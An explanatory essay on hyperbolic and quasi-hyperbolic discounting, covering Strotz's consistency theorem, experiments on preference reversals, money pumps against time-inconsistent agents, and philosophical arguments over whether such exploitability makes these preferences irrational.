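# Money-pumping the hyperbolic discounter: can time-inconsistent preferences be exploited, and are they irrational?

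## What is hyperbolic discounting, and why does it make plans change?

Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a future reward falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. Economists contrast this with exponential discounting, in which each further unit of delay cuts value by the same proportion. Each is a discount function, meaning the weight an agent gives now to a benefit that arrives after a given delay. Unlike an exponential discounter, a hyperbolic discounter can make a plan and later drop it only because time has passed, having learned nothing new. Economists and philosophers have often argued that a trader could exploit such changes of mind with a "money pump" (a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that is certain to leave the agent with less than it began with), and that the agent is therefore irrational. Whether this argument works depends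 a good deal on what changes and when.

Take an agent who can have $60 on day 10 or $100 on day 11. The agent values an amount A at a delay of D days by the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Let k be 1 per day. On day 0 the $60 is ten days off and worth 60/11, or 5.45, while the $100 is eleven days off and worth 100/12, or 8.33. So the agent plans to wait for the $100. On day 10 the $60 is there for the taking and worth 60, the $100 is still a day away and worth 50, and the agent takes the $60. The switch comes late. On day 9 the $100 is still ahead, by 33.33 to 30, and the two values cross only half a day before the $60 arrives.

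The rewards and their dates stay the same, but waiting one more day removes a larger share of a reward's value as the reward gets closer. Delaying a reward from ten days away to eleven removes a twelfth of its value, whereas delaying it from today to tomorrow removes half.

By contrast, an exponential discounter for whom value halves every day values the $60 at 60/1024 (about 0.059) and the $100 at 100/2048 (about 0.049) on day 0. On day 10 it values them at 60 and 50. The ratio is six to five every day from day 0 to day 10, so this agent always prefers the $60. A more patient exponential discounter, for whom value falls by only a tenth per day, always prefers the $100. Impatience alone therefore doesn't cause the switch, since the halving agent cares far less about day 10 than the hyperbolic agent does and still never changes its mind.

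### Why only a constant rate keeps the plan in force

Paul Samuelson introduced exponential discounting to economics in 1937 largely because it was easy to work with, and he thought many of its assumptions were arbitrary (Callender 2021, *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*). Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the first real reason to single it out.

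Strotz imagines a consumer with a fixed stock of consumption to spread over the dates from 0 to T, with no risk and no interest. Standing at date τ, the consumer picks the spending path C(t) that maximises

∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

Here u is the utility of consuming C(t) at date t, and λ is the discount function, with λ(0) = 1. The important feature is that λ depends on the distance t − τ between the benefit and the present. Calendar dates can matter too, but only inside u. (Strotz's example is champagne on September 26. If I value it because that day is my birthday, the value stays put as the day approaches. If I discount it because it is far off, the weight changes as the day comes nearer.)

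The proof then compares the best plan at date 0 with the best plan at some later date s.

1. At date 0, the best plan makes the weighted marginal utility λ(t) · u′(t) equal at every date, where u′(t) is the extra utility from a little more consumption at t. If it were higher at one date than at another, shifting some consumption there would help. So λ must fall, in proportional terms, exactly as fast as u′ rises.
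2. At date s, the consumer solves the same problem with whatever stock is left. Now λ(t − s) · u′(t) must be equal at every remaining date.
3. Suppose the rest of the old plan is still the best one. Then u′(t) follows the same path in both problems, and the proportional rate at which λ falls must be the same at distance t as at distance t − s.
4. This has to hold for every s. The proportional rate is then the same at all distances, and the only such function with λ(0) = 1 is λ(t) = k^t, with k here a constant daily factor. That is exponential discounting.

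Conversely, if the weights are k^t, moving the present forward multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number, so no ranking changes.

Suppose a consumer has $77 to spend over three days, and utility is the logarithm of spending, so the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights on each day. With the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is to spend $42, $21 and $14. The next morning $35 is left, the weights for the two remaining days are 1 and 1/2, and the consumer now wants to spend $23.33 and $11.67, which leaves $2.33 less for the last day than planned. With the exponential weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the plan is $44, $22 and $11, and the next morning the consumer still wants to divide the remaining $33 into $22 and $11.

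Strotz calls exponential discounting "the harmony case" and sees no special reason to expect people to be born discounting that way. People who discount differently may commit themselves in advance or make plans that allow for what their later selves will do.

### Pigeons and savings accounts

The theorem identifies one shape of discount function as stable but doesn't establish which shape real creatures have. One candidate came from animal experiments, as the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses* (2010). Richard Herrnstein's matching law holds that an animal with two sources of reward divides its responses between them in proportion to what each one yields. In 1967 Shin-Ho Chung and Herrnstein reported that pigeons did the same with delay, pecking each key in inverse proportion to its average wait for food, so that a key with half the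 wait got twice the pecks.

Ainslie applied the rule to single choices between rewards at known delays. Value is then proportional to amount divided by delay, which gives a hyperbola. Taken literally, this formula makes an immediate reward infinitely valuable. James Mazur's 1987 version, the formula V = A/(1 + kD) used above, avoids this by adding 1 to the denominator, so a reward with no delay is worth just its amount.

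An animal's pecks are weaker evidence of how it values rewards than they seem. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* points out that matching appears consistently in a particular kind of task, where a reward, once set up, waits until the animal collects it. In such a task, the poorer source is worth an occasional visit, and matching is close to the best available policy. The division of pecks may therefore reflect good foraging as well as discounting.

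Direct choices are better evidence. Ainslie's first experiment, in 1974, tested a consequence of the curve rather than its exact shape. An animal that takes a small reward when it is near should, from far enough away, be willing to act to avoid the temptation. Some pigeons learned to peck a key that prevented the later offer of the small, quick reward. An exponential discounter would have no reason to peck that key. In 1980, college students exposed to irritating noise preferred a short respite at once to a longer one later, but switched when the experimenters added 15 seconds before both. By 1981, two laboratories had observed the preference reversal itself in animals.

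Economists mostly use a simpler function. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, borrowed it from a 1968 model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak of how generations care about one another, and applied it to a single person's successive selves:

U(t) = u(c(t)) + β · [δ·u(c(t+1)) + δ²·u(c(t+2)) + δ³·u(c(t+3)) + …]

The weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting, and β, when it is below 1, marks down everything that isn't happening now. This is quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, discounting. Researchers call the markdown "present bias". Laibson's consumer holds two assets with the same return, one available for spending at once and one whose sale takes a period to yield cash. Seen from today, trading next period's consumption against the period after involves only δ. When next period arrives, the same trade involves βδ. The consumer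 who meant to start saving next year therefore prefers, next year, to put it off again. (The slow asset is useful to this consumer precisely because it is slow.)

In the running example, with days as periods, the agent compares 60 with 100δ before day 10 and 60 with 100βδ on day 10. It switches to the smaller, earlier reward when βδ is below 0.6 and δ is above it. The values Laibson uses to draw the function, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, barely meet this condition. On day 0 the two rewards are worth 32.56 and 53.72, and on day 10 they are worth 60 and 59.40. Under the beta-delta function, the relative value of the two rewards changes only when the earlier one becomes immediate, whereas under Mazur's curve it changes gradually.

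### Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance

People often summarise Strotz's result as "only exponential discounters are consistent". That is too strong, and the missing condition matters for reading the experiments. Consider three occasions for choosing between $60 and $100 a day later:

- the immediate choice, made on day 0: $60 that day, or $100 on day 1;
- the advance choice, also made on day 0: $60 on day 10, or $100 on day 11;
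- the revisited choice, made on day 10: $60 that day, or $100 on day 11.

Stationarity means that adding the same delay to two dated rewards never changes how a person ranks them at a given moment, so the immediate choice agrees with the advance choice. Time consistency means that the ranking of two dated rewards doesn't change as their dates approach, so the advance choice agrees with the revisited one. Time invariance means that preferences depend on how far off rewards are, not on the calendar date of choosing, so the immediate choice agrees with the revisited one.

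Each condition requires two of the three choices to agree, so if any two conditions hold, all three choices agree and the third condition holds too. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proves this for all amounts and dates. For example, time invariance and stationarity together imply time consistency. If someone is indifferent today between two dated payments, then by time invariance they will be indifferent on a later day between payments of the same sizes at the same delays. By stationarity, they will still be indifferent on that later day if both payments are moved to the original calendar dates. They are therefore still indifferent between the original two payments. The proofs of the other two cases are similar.

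The hyperbolic agent picks $60, $100 and $60 on the three occasions. It is time-invariant but fails both of the other conditions. Now consider an agent that is not time-invariant because it uses the same hyperbola but always counts delay from day 0. On day 10 it still values the rewards at 5.45 and 8.33, so it waits for the $100. Its discounting is as far from exponential as the first agent's, yet it never abandons a plan. Strotz's theorem does not cover this agent because the theorem assumes that λ depends only on distance. Under that assumption, time consistency does require exponential discounting.

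In a less artificial example from *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012), a boy's girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks, so he prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks. He also prefers $110 in thirty weeks to $100 in twenty-six. These choices violate stationarity, but he need never revise them. Doubt about payment can have the same effect. Someone who half expects a post-dated cheque to bounce will take cash today over a larger cheque, but will choose the larger of two distant cheques. If the cheques turn out to be good, he will stand by that choice later.

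### What people do when asked twice

Most experiments question people on only one occasion. In a typical one, which Read and colleagues cite, 82 percent of respondents took the smaller reward when it was immediate, and 37 percent took it when it was 26 weeks away. The larger reward came four weeks after the smaller one in both cases. These choices violate stationarity, but we can infer from them how the respondents would choose 26 weeks later only if we assume time invariance.

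Halevy tested all three conditions on the same people. First-year economics students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, then made the same choices with both payments delayed by four weeks. Four weeks later they chose again. They also made the same choices with a tenth of the money, and most were paid at that smaller scale. In the main experiment, with 117 usable subjects, a coin toss decided whether the early or the late choice counted. Students who knew this might have repeated their earlier choices to hedge, so Halevy ran a second experiment, with 59 subjects and a five-week gap, without telling them in advance that they would choose again.

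Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, took a similar design to farming households in rural Nigeria. Each of 240 adults divided ten vouchers between "tomorrow" and "in one month", and again between "in two months" and "in three months". The stakes reached about three days' wages. Two months later the interviewers returned unannounced and let people revise the second division. The two studies used different methods on very different populations, and their results look much alike:

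| Choices satisfied | Halevy, main experiment | Halevy, second experiment | Janssens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationarity and time consistency | 35.0% | 37.3% | 37.1% |
| Stationarity only | 21.4% | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| Time consistency only | 12.8% | 5.1% | 19.2% |
| Neither | 30.8% | 37.3% | 24.2% |

Many people changed their minds, but few did so in the way the hyperbolic model requires, which is to violate both stationarity and time consistency in favour of the earlier reward while remaining time-invariant. In Halevy's experiments, 3 of 117 students and 5 of 59 fit that description. In Nigeria, 10.4 percent violated both conditions in the present-biased direction, and that count does not require invariance. These counts are strict, since a difference of one dollar or one voucher is enough to misclassify a person. When Halevy allows a difference of one line in the choice lists,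 the time-consistent share rises from 48 to almost 60 percent in the main experiment. But the hyperbolic pattern does not become more common, since its share in Nigeria falls from 10.4 to 6.7 percent when Janssens and colleagues ignore differences of one voucher. The Nigerian study may still undercount people who fit the model, because its earliest payment came the next day and it could not detect a bias toward today alone.

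Money trouble explains part of the rest. Among Nigerians who had little access to credit and whose household wealth had dropped sharply in the two months between the visits, 47 percent shifted toward the earlier payment without having violated stationarity, compared with 18 percent of everyone else. The people in that 47 percent hadn't seemed impatient about the present at the first visit, but had since run short of cash.

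Read and colleagues counted switches in each direction. In their first experiment, 128 people chose on four successive Tuesdays between pairs such as £20 and £21 a week later. Between each person's first and final choices on a pair, there were 44 switches toward the sooner reward and 42 toward the later. The second experiment offered 201 Americans a $20 gift certificate in three weeks or $21 in five, then let them choose again three weeks on, when the $20 was available within the hour. Nineteen switched toward the sooner certificate and 20 away from it. One woman who switched to the $20 said she had remembered her husband's birthday. The first experiment is more telling because its participants did violate stationarity in the usual direction. In week 1, 47 percent took the sooner reward when it was immediate and 38 or 39 percent when it was further off. From those choices alone, one would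 expect mostly switches toward the sooner reward, but the switches were almost evenly split.

Results from other two-date studies differ from this one and from each other. By Read and colleagues' tally, patients in an addiction programme switched toward the sooner money 26 times and away from it 4 times, though their first choices weren't binding. MBA students switched toward it 29 times and away from it 66 times. The most lopsided result was for food. People who had chosen a snack a week ahead switched from fruit to junk food 70 times and from junk food to fruit 5 times. Hyperbolic discounting would explain this, but so could hunger at the sight of chocolate, regardless of how people discount time.

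The split between money and other rewards has held up in larger samples. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and, after correcting for selective reporting, estimated β at 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Their earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), covered 62 papers and gave a corrected estimate of 0.87 for money, so the estimated bias for money has shrunk as the evidence has grown, but it hasn't disappeared. It also varies a lot between groups. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, found strong bias for both money and food among 697 low-income Chinese high school students. Money may also be a poor way to measure time preference, since nobody has to spend a payment on the day it arrives.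 Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, in *Measuring Time Preferences*, argue that choices between earlier and later money partly reflect things other than time preference.

The agent in the example is far more present-biased than the average experimental subject. With δ close to 1 over a single day, a person with β = 0.938 reverses only when the smaller reward is worth more than about 94 percent of the larger. That person would plan to wait for $100 instead of taking $95, then take the $95 when the time came, but would never switch from $100 to $60. Neither would a person with β = 0.750.

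Reversals that do occur are also hard to interpret. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, an article in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, considers people who choose in advance and choose again after learning something new. For a broad class of preferences, an observer can rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one, and such data are rare. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, followed a nationally representative sample of Danish adults over time. They could not reject constant, exponential discounting for the population, but they did reject both time consistency and the hypothesis that discounting stayed the same between the two dates. A trader who fitted a discount function to these Danes' answers from the first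 date could not have told from it that their plans would change.

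## How can a trader profit from the change, and who is protected?

The simplest pump uses the $60 and $100 from the first example. Suppose the hyperbolic agent, with k = 1 per day, owns a claim to $60 on day 10, and a trader owns a claim to $100 on day 11.

1. On day 0 the two claims are worth 5.45 and 8.33 to the agent, so it will pay up to $2.88 to swap the $60 claim for the $100 claim.
2. On day 10 they are worth 60 and 50, so it will pay up to $10 to swap back.

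The agent now has the $60 it started with and is up to $12.88 poorer. The trader has the $100 claim back and keeps the cash. An exponential discounter would pay for at most one of these swaps, because it ranks the two claims the same way on both days. (A patient trader could do a little better. The gap between the two values widens before it closes, and on day 7 or day 8 the agent would pay $5 for the first swap.)

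The arithmetic assumes that a payment counts at face value on the day the agent makes it and that the agent can't borrow elsewhere. If the agent could borrow at ordinary interest rates, it could borrow $60 on day 10, repay the loan out of the $100 a day later and keep nearly $40, so it would have no reason to swap back at any price.

This pump also works only once, because on day 10 the agent takes its $60 and there is nothing left to trade. By contrast, an agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, can be pumped repeatedly. Starting with A, it pays to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and is then ready to start over. The hyperbolic agent's preferences contain no such cycle at any one moment, and its ranking of a given pair reverses only once, so the trader needs a new pair of rewards for every round.

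For the average experimental subject, with β at 0.938 for money and δ close to 1, the sums are smaller. If that person held a claim to $95 on one day, they would pay up to $4.69 in advance to swap it for $100 the day after (0.938 × 5). When the $95 fell due, they would pay up to $1.20 to swap back (95 − 0.938 × 100). The total is up to $5.89, which is 1 − β times the smaller reward.

Ainslie describes a pump that needs only one good. A competitor buys the good from the agent when the agent's valuation dips below the exponentially discounted value, and sells it back when the valuation rises. An agent who owns the $100 claim would sell it for $8.33 on day 0 and buy it back for $50 on day 10. That looks much worse than losing $12.88, but it doesn't depend on hyperbolic discounting. The exponential discounter for whom value halves every day would sell the same claim for five cents and buy it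 back for the same $50. Each agent has in effect taken out a ten-day loan at a ruinous rate, and any agent much less patient than the trader will accept such terms. The two-swap pump is the better test of inconsistency, because the agent pays on both dates and gets nothing extra on any date.

### A pump on consumption

The agent can also trade consumption itself instead of claims to money. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example with three days, logarithmic utility, β = 1/2 and δ = 1. The agent starts with 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. It judges plans by

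- ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃) on day 1, and
- ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ on day 2.

These give the same rankings as c₁ · √(c₂c₃) and c₂ · √c₃, which are easier to check by hand. Each day the trader looks for the cheapest bundle the agent will accept.

1. On day 1 the endowment scores 3 × √2 = 4.243. The agent would like its consumption in the ratio 2:1:1, since it gives each later day half the weight of today. The trader offers (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), which scores 2.913 × 1.4565 = 4.243. The agent is exactly indifferent and accepts. (A crumb more would make it eager.) The new bundle adds up to 5.826 units instead of 6, and the trader keeps 0.174.
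2. On day 2 the agent has consumed its 2.91 and holds (1.46, 1.46), which scores 1.4565 × √1.4565 = 1.758. It now wants twice as much today as tomorrow. The trader offers (1.84, 0.92), which scores 1.835 × √0.9175 = 1.758. The agent accepts again, and the trader keeps another 0.160.

The agent has consumed 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, less on every day than its endowment of 3, 2 and 1. The trader has gained 0.334, or about 5.6 percent of the endowment. The endowment already divided consumption between days 2 and 3 in the 2:1 ratio that the agent would want on day 2, but the agent paid the trader on day 1 to move away from that ratio and again on day 2 to return to it.

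Laibson also models the example as a game between the agent and a series of monopolists, one per day, who each make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. This outcome is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only one in which nobody could do better at any stage by acting differently, given what they believe.

### What foresight prevents

Both pumps need an agent that doesn't foresee the second trade. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares two kinds of agent with the same present bias. A naive agent believes that its later selves will share its present preferences. A sophisticated agent knows what those selves will prefer, and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people are a mixture. People join Christmas savings clubs and check into fat farms, which makes sense only if they distrust themselves, yet they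 also keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lacked today.

On day 0, a sophisticated chooser would refuse to swap its $60 claim for the $100 claim, even if the swap were free. It foresees that on day 10 it would hand over the $100 claim and $10 in exchange for $60, leaving it with $50. On day 0 that $50 is worth 4.55, while the $60 claim it already owns is worth 5.45.

In Laibson's example the sophisticated agent knows that whatever it leaves for days 2 and 3 will end up divided 2:1. The trader's first offer will therefore turn into (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which scores only 3.78 on day 1, so the agent declines. Any other offer may as well have the form (c₁, 2z, z), because the day-2 self will get to that ratio anyway. Such a bundle scores √2 · c₁ · z, so it needs c₁ · z = 3 to match the endowment's 3√2. The bundle that meets this condition with the smallest total, c₁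 + 3z, has c₁ = 3 and z = 1, which is the endowment itself, so the trader earns nothing.

Foresight spares the agent the loss but doesn't get it the $100, which on day 0 it would still much rather have. Now suppose the trader adds a clause that forbids swapping back. The sophisticated agent will then pay the same $2.88 that the naive agent paid, and this time it gets what it paid for. Likewise it would accept (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) if nobody could reopen the deal on day 2. The first trade in each pump is a reasonable purchase so long as the second can't happen. (A resolute chooser, who keeps to a plan even when it would otherwise prefer to depart from it, would need no such clause.)

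Buying the clause is what Strotz calls the strategy of precommitment. The agent either removes the later option or arranges a penalty for taking it. Strotz chose to have his own academic salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest by doing so. He wondered why people don't do this more often, and his explanation was that people who are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities will also pay to keep their options open. Naive choosers see no reason to buy the clause because they don't expect to be tempted. Binding commitments therefore appeal mainly to agents who would have refused the pump's trades anyway.

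An agent who can't commit is left with Strotz's other strategy, consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those it will actually follow. This can go badly, as an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin shows. Someone has a coupon for one film, usable on any of four Saturdays, when the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Suppose β is 1/2 and there is no other discounting. Someone without present bias waits for the last film. A naive chooser plans to wait too, but on the third Saturday compares 8 now with half of 13 and uses the coupon. A sophisticated chooser foresees that lapse, so on the second Saturday they would compare 5 with half of 8 and go. Because they foresee this too, they compare 3 with half of 5 on the first Saturday and use the coupon on the worst film.

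Foresight helps when the unpleasant part comes first. Suppose the same person has to give up one of the films to write a report. The naive chooser puts the report off every week and misses the best film, while the sophisticated chooser writes it on the second Saturday. So sophistication protects an agent from a trader who relies on the agent not predicting its change of preference, but not always from its own later choices.

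### Pollak's correction

Strotz's method for finding a consistent plan was wrong. He proposed that the agent replace its discount function with the exponential function that has the same slope at zero delay. The agent would then plan as if its impatience about the next moment applied to the whole future. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, calls the analysis "defective" and credits the economist Robert Pollak with finding the fault in 1968. Pollak worked backward from the last decision, finding what the final self would do with whatever it inherited, then what the self before it would choose knowing this, and so on to the present. Encarnacion, in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, explains the objection, which is that with logarithmic utility, Pollak's method gives the same spending path as naive choice, while Strotz's formula gives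 a different one. Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

Strotz worked in continuous time, but a rough three-day version shows the problem with his method. The consumer again has $77 and hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and splits whatever is left on the second day 2:1. Strotz's method extends the first day's factor of one half, giving an exponential plan of $44, $22 and $11. If the consumer instead works backward from the second day's split, each dollar saved carries a combined weight of 1/2 + 1/3, and it spends $42, $23.33 and $11.67. It would carry out either plan, but on the first day it slightly prefers the one that starts with $42, by 6.132 to 6.129 in utility, so Strotz's plan isn't the best one it would follow. Encarnacion agrees that Strotz picked the wrong rate, but he would keep an exponential function and choose its rate to preserve the original balance between the present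 and the whole future.

The match between naive and sophisticated spending depends on logarithmic utility. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) considers utility functions with marginal utility c^(−θ), where θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. In its basic model, for any discount function, a sophisticated time-inconsistent agent saves a larger share of its wealth than a naive one when θ is above 1 and a smaller share when θ is below 1, except near the end of life, when both save the same share. In Laibson's example, the two agents would therefore spend alike at given prices, and the naive one loses out only because a monopolist can set prices to exploit its mistake.

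### What competition prevents

If traders have to compete, they can't set such prices. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces its endowment, even if its beliefs about its own future behaviour are wrong. In the three-day example, competition drives the price of a unit on any day down to one unit on any other:

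| | One trader at a time | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The naive agent still changes its mind. On day 1 it uses its six units to buy its favourite plan, and on day 2 it trades 1.5 and 1.5 for 2 and 1. But each trade is at the market price, so the agent loses nothing. More generally, an agent that always spends its whole budget at constant prices ends with a bundle worth as much as its endowment, so it cannot end up with less of everything.

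Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out the conditions. Consumers must know current and future prices, which must not change between one date and the next, and their preferences must be time-separable, meaning that the utility of consumption on one date doesn't depend on consumption on another. They also report a counterexample by Laibson and Yariv in which separability fails. The first self cares only about the last period, but the richer the second self is, the less it leaves for that period. The first self may then do best to throw away some of its wealth. The agent in this example is sophisticated, so foresight and competition together don't rule out every Dutch book.

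Trading must also be free. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of the paper, finds that with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only when agents have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. The naive agent in the table trades twice and ends up where it began, so if each trade carries a small fee, it pays two fees for nothing. A sophisticated agent with the same endowment would not trade.

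Laibson describes two common ways economists use the money pump. Some argue that traders will bankrupt consumers with time-inconsistent preferences, who will then hardly matter to the economy. Others argue that since self-impoverishing trades are rare, the preferences must be rare too. Neither conclusion follows if competition removes the trades but leaves the preferences intact.

A firm can profit from a naive customer's change of mind through a single contract. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) gives an example with three periods, zero interest, square-root utility, β = 1/2 and a total income of 1. Without the firm, the customer would plan to consume 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In exchange for the customer's income, the firm offers 8/27 in the first period, followed by a choice between two options. One pays nothing in the second period and 50/27 in the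 third, and the other pays 8/27 in the second and 7/81 in the third. The customer expects to wait for the 50/27, and so values the contract exactly as highly as their own plan. The firm couldn't pay 50/27 out of the customer's income, but it won't have to, because in the second period the customer values the option with the immediate payment at 0.69 and waiting at 0.68. The firm keeps 32 percent of the customer's income.

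Competition would return that profit to customers but wouldn't necessarily get them a good plan. Gottlieb and Zhang judge welfare by long-run preferences, which are those customers would have without present bias. They find that the welfare loss from present bias shrinks toward zero as contracts cover more periods, provided that each customer deals with only one firm and firms know how present-biased the customer is. If customers can sign with several firms at once, as they can with credit cards, the loss remains however long the contracts run.

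Even perfect foresight and perfectly competitive prices can leave an agent worse off than if it had no market to trade in. Laibson changes the endowment to (5/2, 2, 3/2), which still adds up to six units, and makes the agent sophisticated. Prices are one for one. The day-2 self will again divide whatever it has 2:1, so the day-1 self picks the best bundle of the form (c₁, 2z, z) that it can afford, which is (3, 2, 1). By their own standards all three selves like this less than the endowment:

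- the day-1 self scores it 4.24, against 4.33;
- the day-2 self scores it 2, against 2.45;
- the day-3 self gets 1 unit instead of 1.5.

The day-1 self trades because it can't make the day-2 self keep the endowment. If it did nothing, the day-2 self would trade its 3.5 units for 2.33 and 1.17, an outcome the day-1 self values at only 4.12. So the day-1 self consumes an extra half unit. This isn't a Dutch book, because no trader has made a profit and none of the six units has been lost. A binding contract made on day 1 would prevent the loss, but Laibson adds that it would have to allow for unforeseen events and would fail if a third party could offer the day-2 self a way out.

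## Is an agent that can be exploited in this way irrational?

Suppose that no competitor or contract protects the agent, and a trader really does take the $12.88. Those who call the agent irrational argue roughly as follows:

1. If an agent doesn't discount exponentially, its ranking of two dated rewards will sometimes reverse merely because time has passed.
2. If an agent's ranking reverses in this way, a trader can lead it to a sure loss through trades that it accepts.
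3. If an agent's preferences expose it to a sure loss, the agent is irrational.
4. Therefore an agent that doesn't discount exponentially is irrational.

Strotz supplied the theorem behind premise 1 but didn't draw the argument's conclusion. He saw nothing patently irrational in a conflict between a person's present and later selves. Premise 1 is false as it stands, because an agent that isn't time-invariant can discount hyperbolically and never reverse its preferences. Callender first tries to repair the argument by finding a reason why people ought to be time-invariant, but in the end he rejects it.

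### The case for exponential discounting

Callender takes the reason for time invariance from moral philosophy. Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls held that the date of a benefit is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. If so, it is arbitrary to be more patient this year than last year simply because the year has changed, and preferences should be time-invariant. The threat of exploitation is meant to show that they should also be time-consistent. If preferences are both time-invariant and time-consistent, they must also be stationary, and under standard assumptions about utility the agent must discount exponentially.

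The detour is necessary because stationarity has little appeal by itself. For sequences of outcomes, it means that adding the same first item to two sequences never changes their ranking. But someone may prefer a menu of fish, vegetables, fish to one of vegetables, fish, vegetables. If both menus start with an extra night of fish, they may switch to the second because the first now has fish twice in a row. Callender sees nothing irrational in that switch.

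Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, uses exploitation to attack a well-known defence of discounting. Derek Parfit argued that people may care less about their distant future because fewer memories, beliefs and character traits connect them to the person they will be then. Ahmed replies that these connections fade at different rates. Suppose Alice loses half of her memories and a fifth of her character traits every day, and gives the two equal weight. A unit of well-being in two days is then worth 0.68 of a unit tomorrow, but a unit in three days is worth 0.72 of a unit in two days. Her memories fade quickly and leave mostly the longer-lasting traits, so she discounts steeply at first and less steeply later. If she applies the same rule afresh each day, her rankings can reverse.

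Ahmed exaggerates the pattern to show what Alice could lose because of it. In this version, a one-day delay multiplies value by 0.2 if it begins tomorrow and by 0.8 if it begins the day after. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday.

1. On Monday someone offers her 30 extra units on Thursday for 20 of her Wednesday units. To her the 30 are worth 24 Wednesday units, so she accepts and now expects 40 and 90.
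2. On Tuesday she can have 10 extra units on Wednesday for 40 of her Thursday units. To her the 40 are now worth only 8 Wednesday units, so she accepts again and ends with 50 and 50.

She has lost 10 units on each day. The four possible outcomes, with their values in Wednesday units, are:

| Trades accepted | Wednesday, Thursday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60, 60 | 108 | 72 |
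| Monday's only | 40, 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Tuesday's only | 70, 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50, 50 | 90 | 60 |

Ahmed adds in a note that foresight wouldn't save her. That is right if the Tuesday offer is coming whatever she does on Monday. Alice knows that she will accept it, so on Monday she is really choosing between 86 and 90, and she takes the first trade to limit the damage. If the second offer comes only to someone who took the first, she can refuse on Monday and keep her 108. (The $60 and $100 pump can't get round foresight in this way, because an agent that never took the $100 claim has nothing to swap back.)

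Ahmed calls time-inconsistent preferences inefficient, and treats their exploitability as a reason to think them irrational rather than as proof.

### Is a possible loss enough?

Callender doubts premise 3. To exploit Alice, a trader must know that she will change her mind, when she will do so, and at what prices she will trade. Few people meet such a trader, and someone with good reason to expect never to meet one need not worry much about being exploited. He compares an exponential discounter whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with another agent whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.24. If the first two periods together last a lifetime, the two agents never behave differently. Even if they live into the third period, perhaps nobody will offer a bet that exploits the difference in weights.

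Defenders of money pumps can answer that the loss is only a symptom of irrational preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) holds that if some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even if no trader ever turns up. He does agree with Callender that losing to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality, so a convincing pump has to work on an agent that knows about all the offers in advance and uses foresight. Alice's pump meets this condition, provided both offers are certain to come, but the $60 and $100 pump does not.

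An agent with cyclic preferences has a problem at a single moment, since whichever of A, B and C it picks, it prefers one of the others. Alice has a coherent ranking on Monday and a different coherent ranking on Tuesday. If her loss is a symptom of irrationality, the fault must lie in the change between them.

### Changing one's mind for a reason

Many changes in preference are sensible. Callender remarks that if a man said he had bought a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago, we would find him more strange than rational. The Nigerian households that ran short of cash between two interviews had more reason to revise their plans than to keep them.

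Rationality might require only that a person's "ultimate" preferences stay constant, an idea that the philosopher Brian Hedden proposed and then rejected. For example, a person who switches from coffee ice cream to chocolate may always have preferred whichever flavour they would enjoy most at the time. Callender objects that almost any behaviour can be redescribed as consistent in this way, so no experiment could show that anyone had broken the rule.

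None of this applies to the agent with the $60 and the $100, which learns nothing between day 0 and day 10 and values money in hand as it did before. Callender concedes that exponential discounting is the right standard when a person and their circumstances hardly change, as between setting an alarm at night and hearing it in the morning. He suspects that such cases are rare, but many ordinary failures of self-control, including ignoring the alarm, are over within a day.

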